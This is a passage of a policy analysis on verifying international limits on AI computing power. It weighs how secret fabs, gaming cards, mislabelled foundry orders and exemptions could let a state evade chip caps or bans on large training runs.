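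*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that an older system of nuclear inspections, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. But every such programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon, and the stronger system that followed, which relies partly on tips from national intelligence agencies, has had no known major failures. An AI agreement that inspected only declared fabs would have the same weakness as the older system, because it could miss undeclared fabs.

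A secret fab becomes more practical as the amount of computing power that governments need to control falls. Supplying 10,000 H100e a year would take only about 170 wafers a month at 14 nm, using V100-class chips. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that secret fabs could become feasible at lower thresholds, but they expect small hidden data centres to escape inspectors first, because a fab would still be easier to find. That seems right for the next few years, since existing chips are available immediately, while a new fab takes years to build and may never work well.

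### Consumer graphics cards and mislabelled orders

Gaming cards can do AI work but contain neither HBM nor an interposer, so inspectors who count those parts would miss them. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, launched in 2022, can perform about a third as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. About 300,000 of them would match the theoretical 8-bit throughput of 100,000 H100s and, at the launch price of $1,599 each, would cost less than $500 million.

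In practice the cards would be much worse for training large models. Each has only 24 GB of memory, and they exchange data slowly compared with H100s in a server. This penalty is smaller for work that the owner can split into independent pieces, such as running a small model many times.

Epoch's dataset and Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis both exclude gaming cards. Some cheaper data-centre cards are missing too. Nvidia's L40 uses graphics memory instead of HBM, and Epoch rounds its sales down to zero, although one analyst forecast L40 revenue of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. IDC's unexpectedly high count of Nvidia cards in China suggests there could be more than a million such products there.

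*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that pooling consumer cards would cause major problems for verification, and notes that cryptocurrency miners have already pooled computers. It says whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice a large effort. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory in any unmonitored cluster. This would work fairly well for gaming cards, because they would reach the limit at about the same computing power as H100s. For example, 16 H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, about the same as 53 RTX 4090s, which have about as much computing power as 18 H100s. The harder part would be enforcing the limit on cards that millions of people own.

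A customer could also mislabel an AI accelerator by telling the foundry that the large die is for networking, cars or graphics. The Sophgo order shows how much production this can hide, since its dies were enough for about 1.2 million H100e of 910Cs before packaging losses. Inspectors with access to design files should catch such an order, but a rule limited to chips declared as AI accelerators would not cover it.

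Exemptions could create a similar gap. An agreement might allow unlimited production of chips meant only for running models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that owners could probably adapt current chips of this kind for training, and cites someone who has done so with Amazon's Inferentia.

### Which limits each route could defeat

How much each route matters depends on the limit. A cap on a country's total computing power can still work despite some evasion, but a ban on training runs above a certain size can fail because of one hidden cluster.

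Koopmanschap and Barten list strict limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, a violator would need about 32,000 H100e to reach 10²⁷ within a year, but only 32 to reach 10²⁴. Poor connections between chips would raise both chip counts.

| Route | Plausible scale | Cap on total computing power | Ban above 10²⁷ | Ban above 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
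| Older processes | About 100,000 H100e a year | Small effect | Could defeat it | Could defeat it |
| Existing chips | 300,000 to more than 1 million H100e | Serious for a country with little legal supply | Could defeat it | Could defeat it |
| Stored parts | Up to about 1 million H100e | Serious for a country with little legal supply | Could defeat it | Could defeat it |
| Secret fab | Probably nothing for several years, then perhaps tens of thousands of H100e a year | Small effect | Possible later | Could defeat it |
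| Gaming cards | 100,000 H100e per 300,000 cards, on paper | Small effect | Difficult because of slow connections | Could defeat it |
| Mislabelled orders | More than 1 million H100e if nobody checks designs | Serious for a country with little legal supply | Could defeat it | Could defeat it |

A million hidden H100-equivalents would more than double the computing power that Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026, but would add only about 4% to Nvidia's. Hiding that much production would therefore matter far more under a cap on China than under a cap on the United States.

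For a ban above 10²⁷ FLOP, the most urgent tasks are tracing existing chips and inventorying stored parts, since a violator could use either without making another wafer. Fab inspections would also have to include design checks and cover 14 nm lines. For a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, even perfect inspections of every fab wouldn't be enough, because about 100 gaming cards could in theory exceed that limit within a year.
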